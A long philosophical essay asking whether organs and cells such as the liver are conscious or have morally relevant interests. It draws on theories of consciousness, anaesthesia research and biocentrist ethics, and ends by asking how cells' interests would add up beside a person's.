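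*Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that only some levels of the brain's processing give rise to conscious experience. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains tens of billions of neurons, about four fifths of the brain's total. Yet these neurons, with all their channels and connections, apparently add little to a person's experience, since people with severe damage to the cerebellum, and even the few born without one, still see, hear and feel pain.

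Levin could reply that the cerebellum has its own experiences, which the person cannot report. His patchwork view allows this, but the reply undermines the argument from shared mechanisms. Researchers link mechanisms to consciousness largely by comparing brain activity that people can report experiencing with activity that they can't. If the unreported activity may be conscious too, the comparison only identifies what a person needs to have and report experiences. It no longer shows that ion channels or electrical networks are related to experience in general, so finding them in a liver is no evidence as to whether the liver is conscious.

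Levin's essay also argues that the reasons people have for attributing consciousness to one another apply to organs. People usually reason by analogy that others probably have experiences like theirs because they are built and behave similarly. This works well between humans because people share nearly all their features, including whichever ones matter for consciousness, so nobody needs to know which those are. A liver shares only some of these features, so the analogy supports the conclusion that it is conscious only if we already know that the shared features are the ones that matter.

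### The cellular theory of consciousness

The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and their colleagues go further than Levin did in 2022. Under their theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, all living things are conscious and nothing else is. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), Reber, Miller and colleagues say that every cell, including every bacterium, is self-aware and has experiences that feel good or bad. The general idea dates back to at least 1929, when an encyclopaedia entry quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness* described a theory in which each cell has its own consciousness and the self is an amalgam of them all.

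Their evidence is mostly behaviour. They write that bacteria learn by association, form memories, find their way, make decisions, and take risks to help other cells in their colony. They consider it inconceivable that a collection of "dumb" genetic mechanisms could produce all this. They also argue that other theories face an "emergentist's dilemma". If birds had been the first conscious animals, for example, someone would have to explain how conscious birds arose from ancestors with no experience.

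Saying that consciousness began with the first cell does not avoid this dilemma, since it leaves open how unconscious chemistry became a conscious cell. Reber and colleagues admit this and suspect that the answer involves the cell's membrane, receptors and internal skeleton working together. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021) discusses these structures in more detail. But identifying structures that let a cell detect and respond to things does not explain why detecting and responding should feel like something.

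Robinson and colleagues object that the theory confuses cognition with consciousness. Reber and colleagues openly treat the two words, along with "sentience", as loose synonyms. This makes it easy to move from evidence that a cell processes information to the conclusion that it feels. Other authors make the same move through their definitions. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, for instance, defines sentience as the ability to seek beneficial conditions and avoid harm. *E. coli* is sentient in that sense because it swims toward food, but this doesn't show that it feels anything.

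Robinson and colleagues also dispute the evidence about bacteria, in which they find no convincing case of associative learning. Some bacteria respond to one change, such as a rise in temperature, by preparing for another that usually follows, such as a drop in oxygen. But natural selection can produce this link over many generations by favouring mutations that couple the two responses, without any individual bacterium learning. This objection does not apply to the amoebae that changed direction after training, although even associative learning would not show that a cell feels.

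Another of their arguments is less convincing. They conclude that there is no place for consciousness in how a bacterium finds food, because a few chemical reactions and a fairly simple set of equations describe the process. But equations also describe how neurons fire, and a complete account of a human brain's chemistry might not include experience either. The argument does show that we can explain the bacterium's behaviour without assuming it is conscious, so the behaviour is not evidence of consciousness. Humans are different because each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain has experiences.

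Critics have also argued that if every nerve cell were conscious, the nervous system could not carry out reflexes and other processes unconsciously. This does not follow, because a process can be unconscious for the person even if some cell involved in it feels something, just as a company can have no policy on an issue that one of its employees feels strongly about.

Reber and colleagues argue that cells in a body could not cooperate unless each one knew that it and other cells knew things. The quail embryo is a good counterexample. Tension in a sheet of tissue keeps the front half of the embryo from starting a second one, and the cells only have to respond to being pulled.

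### What stops under general anaesthesia?

General anaesthesia seems to stop a person's experience while their cells stay healthy. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls it the one major tool we have for studying consciousness itself. The larger Self disappears, and the same Self returns with its memories when the drug wears off. Levin notes that some patients hallucinate as they wake, and compares this to planarians that grew heads like those of other species after a brief treatment with octanol, then eventually remodelled them back to the normal shape. He suggests that in both cases a disrupted network takes time to return to its usual state.

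Anaesthesia is good evidence that having living cells is not enough for a person to have experiences, and that the way the cells interact matters. It is much weaker evidence about whether the cells themselves have experiences. They may never have had any, or they may go on having them while the person has none. The drug may also affect the cells. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* points out that ether stops a plant from responding without killing its cells, and that single cells can also be anaesthetised. So even if cells do have experiences, we can't assume that anaesthesia stops the person's experiences but leaves the cells unchanged.

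Levin writes that general anaesthetics block gap junctions, so cells lose the electrical communication that, in his theory, held the larger Self together. *Anesthetics and Cell–Cell Communication* gives some support for the claim about gap junctions. It discusses how two inhaled anaesthetics, halothane and isoflurane, might close them through calcium inside the cell.

But *Molecular basis for potentiation of Cx36 gap junction channel conductance* reports that isoflurane makes the main type of gap junction in neurons, which consists of a protein called connexin 36, conduct better. So does octanol, the drug that Levin's laboratory uses to close gap junctions in worms. Mice that lack connexin 36 need less isoflurane or propofol than other mice, which might fit Levin's account, since they have fewer connections to lose. But these mice are awake until they get the drug, so losing the main type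 of gap junction between neurons does not by itself abolish consciousness.

There is stronger evidence that anaesthetics act on targets other than gap junctions. Neurons often inhibit one another with a chemical called GABA, which opens ion channels called GABA-A receptors and usually makes the receiving neuron less likely to fire. Many anaesthetics enhance this effect. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* describes mice with a single changed amino acid in one part of the receptor. The anaesthetics etomidate and propofol do not immobilise these mice, and are less effective at putting them to sleep. If these drugs worked mainly by closing gap junctions, the mutation should make little difference, because it does not affect gap junctions.

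GABA-A receptors are not the whole explanation either. Pal, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Nav1.6 Sodium Channel Activity in Mice Increases In Vivo Sensitivity*, found that mice in which one type of sodium channel is less active are more sensitive to inhaled anaesthetics. Some drugs may also work partly by closing some gap junctions. Levin's broader idea, that a person's consciousness depends on communication between cells, fits all of these findings. But neurons communicate mostly through chemical signals at synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. This removes a reason to think that gap junctions in the skin or liver have a special connection with consciousness.

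Reber and colleagues suggest that plants feel pain, because plants are sensitive to anaesthetics and some make their own when wounded. Robinson and colleagues reply that anaesthetics act on ion channels and other proteins shared by plant and animal cells, so they should affect plants whether or not plants feel anything. The plant's own compounds, such as cocaine and morphine, are released when an animal breaks open the cells or vessels that store them, and they act on the animal.

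Another problem is that researchers usually measure responses, not experiences. Pal and colleagues counted a mouse as anaesthetised when it no longer turned over after they put it on its back. This is a reasonable sign of unconsciousness in a mouse because the same drugs make humans both unresponsive and unconscious. Nobody has a similar basis for interpreting a plant or a single cell that stops moving.

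### What theories of consciousness imply for a liver

*Brains and Where Else?* (Rouleau and Levin, 2026) examines the leading theories of consciousness and concludes that most contain nothing that singles out brains. It attributes researchers' focus on brains largely to convention and a lack of imagination. Robinson and colleagues disagree, writing that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to animals with neurons and a sufficiently complex brain. But this contradicts their own description of one of these theories as attributing some consciousness even to simple, non-living systems.

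**Global workspace theory** holds that many specialised brain processes work unconsciously at the same time. A sight, sound or memory becomes conscious when it is strong or important enough to enter a central network, which makes it available to the other processes. The blog post *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) notes that if this were the whole theory, an office computer network might have a basic workspace. A supporter can reply that the theory assumes a body with senses, memory and imagination.

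This reply is good because the theory grew out of experiments on why people notice some things and miss others. The theory explains which information becomes conscious in a creature already capable of consciousness. Removing its references to neurons makes it a much more ambitious theory, which those experiments did not test. Even under that broader theory, a liver would be a poor candidate for consciousness. Its cells pass calcium signals to one another, but most of them do similar work, so there are few specialised processes to compete for access to a workspace or use the information that enters it.

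**Integrated information theory** allows for consciousness in a wider range of systems. It uses a quantity called $\Phi$ (phi) to measure how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Any system with some $\Phi$ is a candidate for consciousness, including a cell. But under the theory's exclusion rule, when two candidate systems overlap, only the one with the higher $\Phi$ is conscious.

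Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cell in a liver has a $\Phi$ of 5, the whole liver has a $\Phi$ of 2, and no other group that includes liver cells has a $\Phi$ above 5. Each cell is then conscious and the liver is not. If stronger connections between the cells raised the liver's $\Phi$ to 8, above that of every overlapping group, the liver would become conscious and its cells would stop being conscious, so the two would never be conscious at the same time. Similarly, a neuron in the conscious part of a person's brain has no experience of its own, although it might regain some if anaesthesia broke up that larger system.

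The theory therefore allows a person and their liver to be conscious side by side, but not one conscious agent inside another. Agents in the minimal sense can still be nested, since the rule applies only to experience. In practice, nobody can calculate $\Phi$ for anything as large as a liver.

**Theories based on bodily regulation** hold that feelings such as hunger and breathlessness help an organism keep itself alive. Rouleau and Levin think these theories could apply to single cells, which also have to keep themselves alive. But some of the theories require more than regulation. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, which discusses a book by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, explains that he thinks consciousness depends on sensing, but does not consider sensing a primitive form of it. According to *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, Anil Seth argues that only living things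 can be conscious, which does not imply that all living things are.

Another theory in this family, the Living Mirror theory, does count all living systems as conscious. *What Is Consciousness?* explains that the theory locates consciousness in an organism's whole interaction with its surroundings. The paper compares this to running, which needs legs but also ground and gravity, and so does not take place in the legs. Under this theory a bacterium would be conscious, but it may not make sense to ask whether a person's liver is, because the liver is only part of an organism.

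### Why a liver's silence proves little

In his essay, Levin dismisses the objection that nobody feels their liver being conscious, pointing out that you don't feel other people being conscious either. He is right that introspection cannot settle the matter. A liver could not describe an experience even if it had one, so the lack of reports should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability that it is conscious, in either direction.

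Rouleau and Levin compare our ignorance of what our tissues experience to our ignorance of what happens in the half of the brain that does not speak. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Afterward, usually only the left hemisphere can talk. In a typical experiment, researchers briefly show a picture of a spoon to the right hemisphere alone. The patient says they saw nothing, but their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out a spoon from a set of hidden objects.

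An organ's inability to speak does not prove that it has no experiences. The brain's right hemisphere usually cannot speak either, but there is other evidence that it is conscious, and nobody has comparable evidence about a liver. The right hemisphere can answer questions by hand and is built much like the left, and patients who have lost most of their left hemisphere remain conscious.

Levin hopes to build interfaces through which organs can communicate. These could be medically useful, but their output would need careful interpretation. Software that turned measurements of liver enzymes into sentences could easily report that the liver was in pain because its programmers had chosen that word, whether or not the liver felt anything.

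Robinson and colleagues recommend looking for features that accompany basic consciousness in humans and checking which other organisms have them. One candidate is learning to connect two events separated by a short gap. In some experiments, people learned to blink at a tone that ended shortly before a puff of air only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. Researchers could test whether a tissue can learn across such a gap. However, a chemical that lingered in the cells after the first event could also link the two events, without anything in the tissue noticing the connection.

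## Does having goals give a part interests of its own?

A surgeon can remove more than half of a healthy person's liver and transplant it into someone with liver failure. The part left in the donor grows back to roughly full size within a few months, then stops. This tissue pursues a goal in the minimal sense. The donor clearly has an interest in the liver's recovery, but it is harder to say whether the liver does too. If it does, an infection that stops the regrowth is bad for the liver as well as for the donor.

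There is little reason to think that a liver feels anything, so an argument for its interests would have to start from what it does:

1. The liver pursues a goal.
2. The goal is the liver's own, and not just a goal that the body pursues by means of the liver.
3. If a goal is a thing's own, then reaching it is good for that thing and falling short is bad for it. In other words, the thing has an interest in reaching it.
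4. If a thing has interests, they matter morally for its own sake.
5. Therefore, the liver's interest in regrowing matters morally for the liver's own sake.

Environmental philosophers developed most of this reasoning for trees and other whole organisms. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* examines the step from functions and goals to interests. These philosophers wrote much less about organs and cells, so applying their views to body parts often goes beyond what they said.

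### Interests that depend on feeling

Peter Singer holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it would suffer, but a stone has no such interest because nothing done to it could affect its welfare. Joel Feinberg likewise ties interests to conscious wishes and aims, and thinks a plant needs water only in the sense that a car needs petrol. Both would reject premise 3 for anything that cannot feel. On their view, if the donor's liver stops growing, the donor may suffer, but nothing bad has happened to the liver.

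Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings* supports this position with a thought experiment in which an accident permanently destroys your capacity for consciousness but leaves your body alive. Most people think that this life would no longer be valuable to them, which suggests that they value the experiences life makes possible, not life itself. This is persuasive about what matters to a person but less so about the body, since someone could agree that the person has lost everything and still think that gangrene would be bad for the living body.

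Those who think plants have interests reply that a being can *have* an interest in something without *taking* an interest in it. Gary Varner points out that sailors needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. But the sailors suffered from scurvy, so Singer can explain their interest in vitamin C by how its absence made them feel. The example shows that a being can have interests it doesn't know about, but it doesn't show that a being without feelings can have interests.

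Evidence that a liver can feel would not support premise 3 either. On Singer's view, a liver that could feel would have an interest in feeling better, which might have little to do with its goal. If regrowing hurt, the liver could have an interest in not regrowing.

### Why life-based views stop at organisms

Biocentrists hold that all living things matter morally, including those that feel nothing. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that it is hard to deny that plants have interests, because they tend to maintain and heal themselves. Paul Taylor described each organism as a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life" that pursues its own good in its own way. Varner held that an organism without feelings has an interest in whatever helps its parts perform their biological functions.

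A liver cell seems to fit these descriptions too, since it is alive, repairs its own membrane, and has parts with functions. If an amoeba has a good of its own, it seems odd to deny one to a neutrophil, which crawls and swallows its prey in much the same way.

Part of the explanation is that biocentrists were arguing with people who would protect only animals, and with people who wanted to extend moral status to species and ecosystems. The philosopher John Basl calls the resulting position Teleological Individualism. On this view, organisms have goals, while herds and ecosystems are only collections of organisms. In *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, Basl argues that such a view needs a principle for deciding which things have goals as wholes. Having goal-directed parts cannot be enough, because then the endocrine system, the body's hormone-producing glands, might also count as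 a goal-directed whole.

Many biocentrists find their principle in natural selection. Hearts pump blood because animals with better hearts left more offspring, not because better hearts left more hearts. If natural selection acts only on whole organisms, perhaps only whole organisms have goals of their own. Basl considers three views about where selection acts, and argues that none of them supports this conclusion:

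- **Selection acts wherever it is convenient to describe it.** An organism's goals would then depend on which description a biologist happened to prefer.
- **Selection really acts at several levels.** Some groups of organisms would then have goals too.
- **Selection acts at only one level.** If that level is the gene, as Richard Dawkins argued, organisms are the vehicles by which genes spread, but groups can be vehicles too. If it is the organism, this has to be true as a matter of fact, and biologists have found apparent examples of selection between groups.

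Basl is mainly concerned with groups of organisms, but one can extend his argument to cells. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, the variation must affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring must inherit it. Cells inside a healthy body can meet all three. B cells are white blood cells that can develop into antibody-producing cells. During an infection, some of them mutate their antibody genes as they divide, and those whose antibodies bind the pathogen best tend to survive and multiply. If selection gives organisms goals of their own, it seems to do the same for B cells.

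### Basl's dilemma

Biocentrists who rely on natural selection usually draw on etiological function, which defines what a part is for by the effects its ancestors were selected for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is its function. A heart is therefore defective if it cannot pump, but not if it pumps silently.

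Basl turns this into an account of welfare. An organism without feelings has something as an end if natural selection, acting on individual organisms, favoured it among the organism's ancestors. Things are good for the organism if they promote these ends and bad for it if they frustrate them. Weedkiller is therefore bad for weeds, even when it is useful to gardeners.

According to Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl argues that biocentrists face a dilemma. If a history of selection does not give a thing welfare, Basl sees no other good way to explain how a tree could have any, and biocentrism fails. If it does, then artifacts and some groups of organisms also have welfare, though ecosystems do not. A corkscrew would qualify because its designer chose the spiral for gripping corks. Biocentrists could insist that only natural selection counts, but then trees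 would have no ends if God had designed them for a purpose, which seems strange.

Basl accepts that trees and corkscrews have welfare but denies that this gives them moral status, so he rejects premise 4 of the argument about the liver. He asks readers to imagine the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining possessions before she dies. Most people would agree that she owes the possessions nothing. Moosavi replies that we would expect the same judgment if the possessions had no interests at all. If they do have interests, Basl still has to explain why those interests never matter.

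It is unclear whether a heart would also have welfare on Basl's account. In his paper on the trilemma, Basl treats a human being as a goal-directed whole in a way that a heart is not, because selection favoured hearts for what they did for the organism. But a corkscrew's designer chose its features to serve the people who use it, and if serving someone else's purposes does not stop a corkscrew from having welfare, it should not stop a heart either. Moosavi similarly objects that Basl's account cannot separate the ends of organisms from those of their parts, since selection shaped both.

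Cells have a better claim to interests of their own than hearts do, because every cell in a human body descends from free-living cells that predate animals, and selection acted on those ancestors as whole organisms. Applied literally, Basl's definition might give a neutrophil some of its free-living ancestors' ends. Basl does not draw this conclusion, and he could avoid it by restricting his definition to things that are organisms now.

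### Problems with relying on history

The philosopher Mark Bedau imagined a stick that floats down a river, catches on a rock, and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays there because of an effect it produces, much as hearts exist because of an effect they produce. But nobody thinks the stick is there *in order to* create the backwash. Bedau also described clay crystals that copy themselves and compete, and so meet the conditions for natural selection. Moosavi argues that even if we said the stick or the crystals had "ends", it would not follow that reaching those ends did them any good.

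Effects that selection favoured in the past may also be harmful now. Snowshoe hares turn white in autumn because white fur hid their ancestors in the snow. In a winter without snow, predators can easily see a white hare. A defender of the etiological account can say that the selected end was camouflage and white fur was only a means. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what would help the hare today to choose between two descriptions of the past. The account was supposed to derive what is good for the hare from its history.

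Synthetic biology raises another problem. Suppose researchers used simple chemicals to build a cell identical to a natural bacterium. On Varner's account, damaging its membrane would not harm it, because its parts would have no history of natural selection. Basl can avoid this result because he also counts selection by designers. But if an identical cell formed by chance, it would have no welfare on his account either.

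### Self-maintenance as an alternative

In 2012 the philosopher Sune Holm proposed that an organism without feelings has an interest in whatever helps it maintain itself. On this view, the synthetic cell has an interest in an intact membrane because the membrane keeps it alive now, whatever its origin. Holm's *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017) returns to this kind of account and criticises Basl and his co-author Ronald Sandler for relying on selection.

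Holm was writing about organisms, but if we extend his proposal to body parts, it supports attributing interests to cells more than to organs, as organisational closure does, because cells do more to maintain themselves than a liver does. An infection that kills liver cells would be bad for each cell it kills, but it is less clear that it would also be bad for the liver as something with interests of its own.

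Under the proposal, even a cell's interests can differ from its goals. A neutrophil pursues bacteria, but swallowing them often shortens its life. On Holm's account, the cell therefore has an interest in surviving but none in catching the bacteria. So Premise 3 would be false even for a cell that clearly had interests.

The proposal may also attribute interests to too many things. A candle flame also helps to maintain itself by melting wax and drawing in air. Holm accepts that flames have interests, but adds that these need not matter morally. Some philosophers instead require a self-maintaining system to produce distinct parts that make different contributions. Moosavi discusses Justin Garson's counterexample, panic disorder. A panic attack makes a person watch their body anxiously for signs of another and avoid the place where it happened, so they never learn that the place is safe. Both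 changes help the disorder continue, but we would hardly say that a therapist who cures the disorder acts against its interests.

It is also unclear why the ability to maintain oneself should matter so much. A patient on a ventilator cannot keep themselves alive, but an infection harms them no less than it would harm anyone else.

### Whose goal is it?

Moosavi thinks that selection and self-maintenance both fail as accounts of interests because they describe what causes a thing to exist or continue, and no such description implies that its continuing is *good*. She prefers a different theory of functions, defended by Bedau and Peter McLaughlin, in which saying that a part has a function already assumes that someone or something benefits when the part works.

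Pumping is a function of the heart, but thumping isn't, because only pumping benefits the animal. The heart's ends are therefore derivative, which means they count as ends only because they serve the ends of something else. A car's ends are derivative too. Its function is to carry people and not to pollute the air, because only carrying them is useful to them. But a tree's survival is an end whether or not it serves anything else, so the tree itself must be what benefits when its roots work.

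If this is right, premise 2 is false for hearts, and probably for livers. There is evidence that a liver adjusts its target size to the needs of the animal it is in, rather than restoring a size of its own. In 1987 Igal Kam and colleagues reported that livers from small dogs grew after transplantation into larger dogs, until their size suited the new body.

It is less clear that all of a cell's ends are derivative. Moosavi gives the example of a Merino sheep, which people bred for its wool. Producing wool is a derivative end because it serves the farmer, but the sheep also has ends of its own, such as staying alive. A cell could similarly serve the body and still have ends of its own. One way to find out is to remove the beneficiary and see which ends remain. We would still regard the sheep as trying to survive in a world without humans. A cell taken from a person's airway and kept in a dish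 goes on repairing its membrane and holding its voltage steady, although this no longer benefits the person. A heart can also beat outside the body for a while, but its pumping then has no purpose.

Moosavi could reply that this begs the question by assuming that the cell can benefit. But the amoeba case depends on the same kind of assumption. Moosavi says that her argument cannot independently establish which things have interests, and only shows what people already assume when they attribute functions. People who attribute functions to the parts of an amoeba usually assume that the amoeba benefits. With a liver cell, they could equally well assume that the cell, the person, or both benefit.

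### Cells that kill themselves

These accounts disagree most clearly about cells that kill themselves. A human hand is paddle-shaped at first, and the fingers separate partly because the cells between them die this way. The most common form of this programmed cell death, apoptosis, uses the cell's own energy and machinery. In one version, the cell's mitochondria leak a protein that switches on enzymes called caspases. These cut up the cell's internal skeleton and other proteins, and activate another enzyme that cuts up its DNA. The cell shrinks and breaks into pieces wrapped in membrane, which display a molecule that prompts other cells to eat them.

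As the common form of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* develops, it makes 1,090 cells, not counting those that produce eggs and sperm, and the same 131 of them die in nearly every worm. If a mutation disables the gene *ced-3*, which makes a caspase, almost all of the 131 survive, and the worm still looks and behaves much like any other.

Tumour cells often survive by blocking apoptosis. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, the cells make large amounts of a protein called BCL-2, which keeps their mitochondria from leaking. The drug venetoclax blocks BCL-2, and many of the cancer cells then kill themselves. The accounts, applied to cells, judge these cases very differently:

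| What interests depend on | A cell that dies on cue | A tumour cell that avoids death |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | No effect on its interests unless it feels | No effect on its interests unless it feels |
| The function for which selection favoured it in the body | Good for the cell | Bad for the cell |
| Self-maintenance | Bad for the cell | Good for the cell while it lasts |
| The ends of the whole animal | Good for the animal, and the cell has no stake | Bad for the animal, and the cell has no stake |

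The second row is hard to believe. It implies that the 131 extra cells in the mutant worm are worse off for being alive, and that venetoclax benefits a leukaemia cell by making it kill itself. Basl's definition does not imply this, since it assigns ends only to organisms. Someone who extends it to cells could also base their ends on a different period of selection. A cell's free-living ancestors survived and divided, so perhaps its end is to do the same. Within the leukaemia, cells that made more BCL-2 left more descendants, so selection has favoured avoiding death. The same death can therefore be good or bad for the same cell, depending on which period of selection counts.

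On the self-maintenance view, death is bad for the cell, which is the more natural answer. But a healthy cell does not keep itself alive alone. In 1992 the biologist Martin Raff proposed that nearly all mammalian cells kill themselves unless other cells keep signalling them not to. If so, the body helps to maintain the cell partly by restraining the machinery the cell makes for killing itself. One could describe the cell as a self-maintaining system that needs outside help, or as a properly working part of a larger system. Its death is clearly bad for it only on the first description.

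The disagreement is about which facts determine what, if anything, is good for a cell. Observing the cell more closely would not settle this, since biologists already know which enzymes kill it and which signals activate them.

### Could agency matter without feeling?

Some philosophers have recently defended a basis for moral status other than feeling or being alive. In *How to Count Animals* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that a being that has preferences about the world and acts on them could matter morally even if it felt nothing. Frustrating those preferences would then wrong it, though it would not suffer. Singer would reply that getting what it wants cannot matter to a being that never feels anything. Kagan's supporters can answer that people often want things they will never experience, such as the success of their children after their own death, and that these wishes still seem to count.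 But people with such wishes are conscious, so the example does not show that an unconscious being's wishes would count too.

On this view, a liver could have interests of its own only if it had the right kind of agency, and correcting errors is not enough. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, considers whether agency could give AI systems moral status even if they are not conscious. It focuses on agents that pursue goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding forms of agency also involve reflecting on one's own beliefs and desires, and endorsing or rejecting them.

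Psychologists can test animals for something like beliefs and desires. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, away from the lever. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those that had been made ill pressed it less than the others. They had never become ill after pressing the lever, so they seem to have combined their knowledge that pressing produced pellets with their reduced desire for them. Rats pressing only out of habit would have pressed as much as the others.

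The experiments that trained amoebae to crawl toward the positive electrode did not include this step. Researchers could add it by training amoebae to crawl that way for a particular food, making that food harmful to them while the field is off, and then switching the field back on without any food. If these amoebae no longer crawled toward the positive electrode, but others that had met a different harmful food still did, this would be some evidence of a desire that can change separately from what the cell has learned. The existing results fit a simpler explanation, that training only links the electric field to a direction of movement.

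Nobody has shown that a neutrophil can use its information about bacteria to pursue a different goal, although one that follows a pipette of bacterial fragments may look as though it falsely believes there are bacteria ahead. Reflection would require much more, since a cell or tissue would have to represent its own goal and be able to reject it. Researchers would first have to show that the liver can learn to do something for a reward, as Levin predicts tissues can.

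## How would the interests of parts count beside those of the whole?

If a donor's liver had interests of its own, an infection would harm both the donor and the liver. Adding the two harms together may count one harm twice. Similarly, an economist who added every household's savings to the country's total household savings would report double the true amount.

Adding is not always a mistake. When a child falls ill, the parent suffers too, and these are two harms even though one causes the other. The difficulty arises only if the liver's good is part of what the donor's good consists of. Say the infection does 10 units of harm to the donor and 3 to the liver, and that 2 of those units are one and the same harm, such as a pain that both of them feel. Four rules give four different totals:

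| Rule | Total harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the largest subject | 10 | Ignores the liver |
| Count only the smallest subjects | 3 | Ignores the donor |
| Count each distinct harm once | 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 | Seems to undercount people who share a pain |
| Count every subject in full | 10 + 3 = 13 | Counts the shared harm twice |

### Whom to count

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China using two-way radios to do the work of a brain's neurons. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (Tomasik, 2015) points out that if this produced a mind, the citizens would still be conscious while taking part, so it would be wrong to count only the collective mind. It would also be wrong to count only the citizens, since the collective mind would have experiences that none of them had. Either rule would also lack a clear stopping point, because the smallest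 subject in a body might be an atom, and the largest subject that includes the body might be the whole universe.

Counting every subject in full creates a different problem. You would survive the loss of any one skin cell, so your body without that cell seems as good a candidate for being a person as your body with it. There are trillions of these overlapping bodies, and more of them in a large man than in a small one. If each counted in full, hitting the large man's hand with a hammer would be far worse than hitting the small man's, which almost nobody believes. Tomasik also asks whether each chamber of the heart counts in addition to the heart, and whether pairs of cells count. A man's 36 trillion cells make about 650 trillion trillion pairs. For now, Tomasik counts the most salient units at each salient level and weights them by how sentient they seem, but he admits this is a makeshift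 approach.

The remaining rule, counting each distinct harm once, works well for the overlapping bodies because they share all their pains. It seems to fail when two people share only a few of their pains. If a link between two friends' brains let them both feel the same hand, and someone hit it with a hammer, both would be in agony, though there might be just one pain. A doctor who counted that pain once might give the last painkillers to two strangers in moderate pain instead.

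Some philosophers defend the rule by arguing that how bad a sensation is depends largely on the rest of the mind it belongs to. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. The twins may share the taste, but only Krista enjoys it and only Tatiana is disgusted. The two friends would likewise each have their own fear and distress, so counting each distinct experience once still gives nearly two people's worth of suffering. By the same reasoning, a liver with feelings would count separately from the donor, because it would share so little of the donor's mental life.

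This seems to me the best of the four rules, but it has two weaknesses. First, if a dedicated brain circuit produced the unpleasantness of pain, the two friends might share that too, and the defence would fail. Second, the rule works best for experiences. If a liver can have interests without feeling anything, it has no experience that could be the same as the donor's. Regrowth would satisfy both the liver's interest and the donor's, but these could still be separate interests, just as a single goal can win a match for a team and a bet for a spectator.

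### Thirty-six trillion cells

Weighting matters even more for cells than for organs, because there are so many of them. Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, estimate that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells, a 60-kilogram woman 28 trillion, and a ten-year-old child 17 trillion. If each of the man's cells counts for a fraction $w$ of a person, and their interests simply add up, the cells together outweigh him when

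$$w > \frac{1}{36\ \text{trillion}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-14}$$

If a person's 36 trillion cells together counted for as much as one person, each cell would count for about 3 parts in 100 trillion of a person. If each cell counted for a billionth of a person instead, together they would count for as much as 36,000 people.

The cell counts are rough, and estimates for a given cell type commonly differ between studies by a factor of two to four, occasionally twenty. About 29 trillion of the man's cells are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. Leaving them out raises the break-even weight to about 14 parts in 100 trillion, but a weight of one billionth is still thousands of times higher.

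Some people would take this result to refute the idea that cells have interests. The same argument arises for microbes, and a human body carries about as many bacteria as it has cells of its own. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that if a microbe's life had the same weight as a person's, taking antibiotics would seem monstrous. They do not say whether to accept such a conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it. They also quote the philosopher Jeff Sebo's remark that he should not devote his life to the microbes in and on his body, and complain that his reason is unclear.

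However, the arithmetic alone cannot show that cells have no interests. It relies on three assumptions: that cells have interests, that each cell's interests weigh more than the break-even amount, and that small interests can add up to outweigh a large one. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject any of the three. For example, many people think that no number of mild headaches could be worse than a death, and they could likewise think that no number of cells' small interests could outweigh those of the whole.

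Another response is to give cells a tiny weight or none. Tomasik and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser disagreed about this in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) published. Tomasik thinks a thing's weight shrinks the less it resembles a clear case of a mind, but never reaches zero. Muehlhauser thinks it does become indistinguishable from zero for moral purposes, just as an electron is not furniture even to a very small degree. The disagreement would hardly matter for a single cell, but with 36 trillion cells, a tiny weight keeps their combined interests from outweighing those of the whole only if it is below the break-even point. Choosing a weight because it gives a comfortable answer doesn't support that answer, and nobody has a method that could distinguish one part in 10 trillion from one part in 1,000 trillion.

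### Where the interests diverge

The interests of a body and its parts would usually coincide. Cells need the oxygen and food the body supplies, so treating the donor's infection is good for the donor, the liver and nearly all of the liver's cells. Counting the cells' interests doesn't change what the doctor should do for the donor.

Adding cells' interests to a person's could change which patient a doctor should treat. At the man's break-even weight, he and his cells together count as two people, the woman and her cells as about 1.8, and the child and her cells as about 1.5. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug would then have a reason to give it to the man. This is a serious objection to simply adding the interests together, and it applies even when nobody's interests conflict with those of their own cells.

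Chemotherapy looks like the clearest conflict between the interests of cells and those of the patient, since it kills tumour cells along with many healthy cells in the bone marrow and gut. Even so, more cells would survive the next few months with treatment than without it, because a tumour of a billion cells is a tiny fraction of the body's 36 trillion, and the other cells die too if the patient dies. The case against treatment would be stronger if each tumour cell had a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, but claiming that cells have such a right goes much further than claiming that they have an interest in survival.

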